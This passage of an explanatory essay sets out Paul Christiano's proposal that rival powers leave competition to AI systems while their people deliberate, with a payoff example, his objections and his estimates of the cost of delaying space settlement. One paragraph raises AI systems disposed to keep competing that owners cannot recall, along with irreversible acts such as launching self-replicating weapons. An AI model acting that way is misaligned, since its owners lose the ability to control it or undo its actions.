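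Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an alternative to waiting. He doubts that rivals could easily agree to stop competing while they work out what they want, because they would have to halt economic growth as well as fighting if growth could give anyone an advantage later. Instead, each side would leave the competing to AI systems, which would earn money, build infrastructure and keep their owners safe. Meanwhile, the people would deliberate at their own pace, and later tell the AI systems how to use what those systems had gained.

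On this view, settling the asteroids doesn't have to end reflection, because a power can claim resources in the first few years and decide decades later how to use them.

The idea can make launching more attractive than waiting. Suppose that in the original example a launch cost each power 4 points in lost deliberation, and that Christiano's arrangement saves them. Launching alone is then worth 12 and a mutual race 8, while waiting together is still worth 10. Launching is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both powers launch and get 8. That is less than they would get by waiting together, but more than the 4 they would get from the original race. If a failed attempt to wait always ended in that original race, separating competition from deliberation would be the better plan unless the chance of waiting successfully was more than two-thirds.

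The plan needs AI systems that act for their owners. If a power can compete only by handing control to systems disposed to keep competing, its people never get to act on what they decide. Some damage would also be irreversible. For example, owners who became wiser could not recall a probe that had carried a self-replicating weapon to another star.

Christiano raises several objections himself, and he finds persuasion the hardest. People need to talk to reflect well, but rivals have reasons to mislead each other, filter what they say and exploit each other's fears. Each might then rush to become smarter than the other, which is the sort of race they wanted to keep out of their deliberations. They could instead think separately for a long time, but one of them might become hostile before they met again.

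Bargaining power is a second link between talking and competing. If people talk slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, one side may become far stronger before they agree on anything. Both sides would have signed a fair deal when neither knew who would win, but the winner no longer needs one. This is the shrinking surplus that Moorhouse describes. Christiano's remedies, which he admits are odd, include a quick, minimal agreement that both sides will avoid learning who is ahead until they settle on better terms. He also suggests that the winner could divide the resources according to a careful prediction of what the two sides would have agreed to before either knew who would win.

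He also worries about losing competition's useful check on bad reasoning. A group that could never lose its resources might hold on to absurd beliefs indefinitely and devote a galaxy to them.

In a discussion of the idea, a commenter suggested that ordinary humans might deliberate so slowly that the fastest probes would be ready to leave before they finished. Christiano agreed that this was possible. He had been imagining ten years or more of deliberation, perhaps up to a generation, and wasn't sure that was realistic. He still expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space, and thought the world would probably drop the rule that whoever reaches a star first owns it. His best single guess, which he didn't think was very likely to be right, was that people would take years or decades to make up their minds, and that agreements reached very quickly beforehand would keep the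 slow ones from falling far behind.

He thought such agreements were worth having because he estimated that waiting would lose very little. He put the loss from delaying settlement at roughly a billionth of its value per year, because most of what humanity could reach is so far away that leaving a little later makes almost no difference to how much remains within reach. At that rate, ten years of deliberation would lose one part in 100 million, and a million years would lose about a tenth of one percent. Ten years would therefore be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of wasting everything by more than one in 100 million.

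That figure applies when everybody waits. If industry doubles every month, a power that waits alone can lose a third of its share of the Solar System in one month. An agreement that guaranteed latecomers their share would bring a power's loss from waiting much closer to what it would lose if everybody waited. The powers could give up a great deal for such an agreement and still come out ahead.
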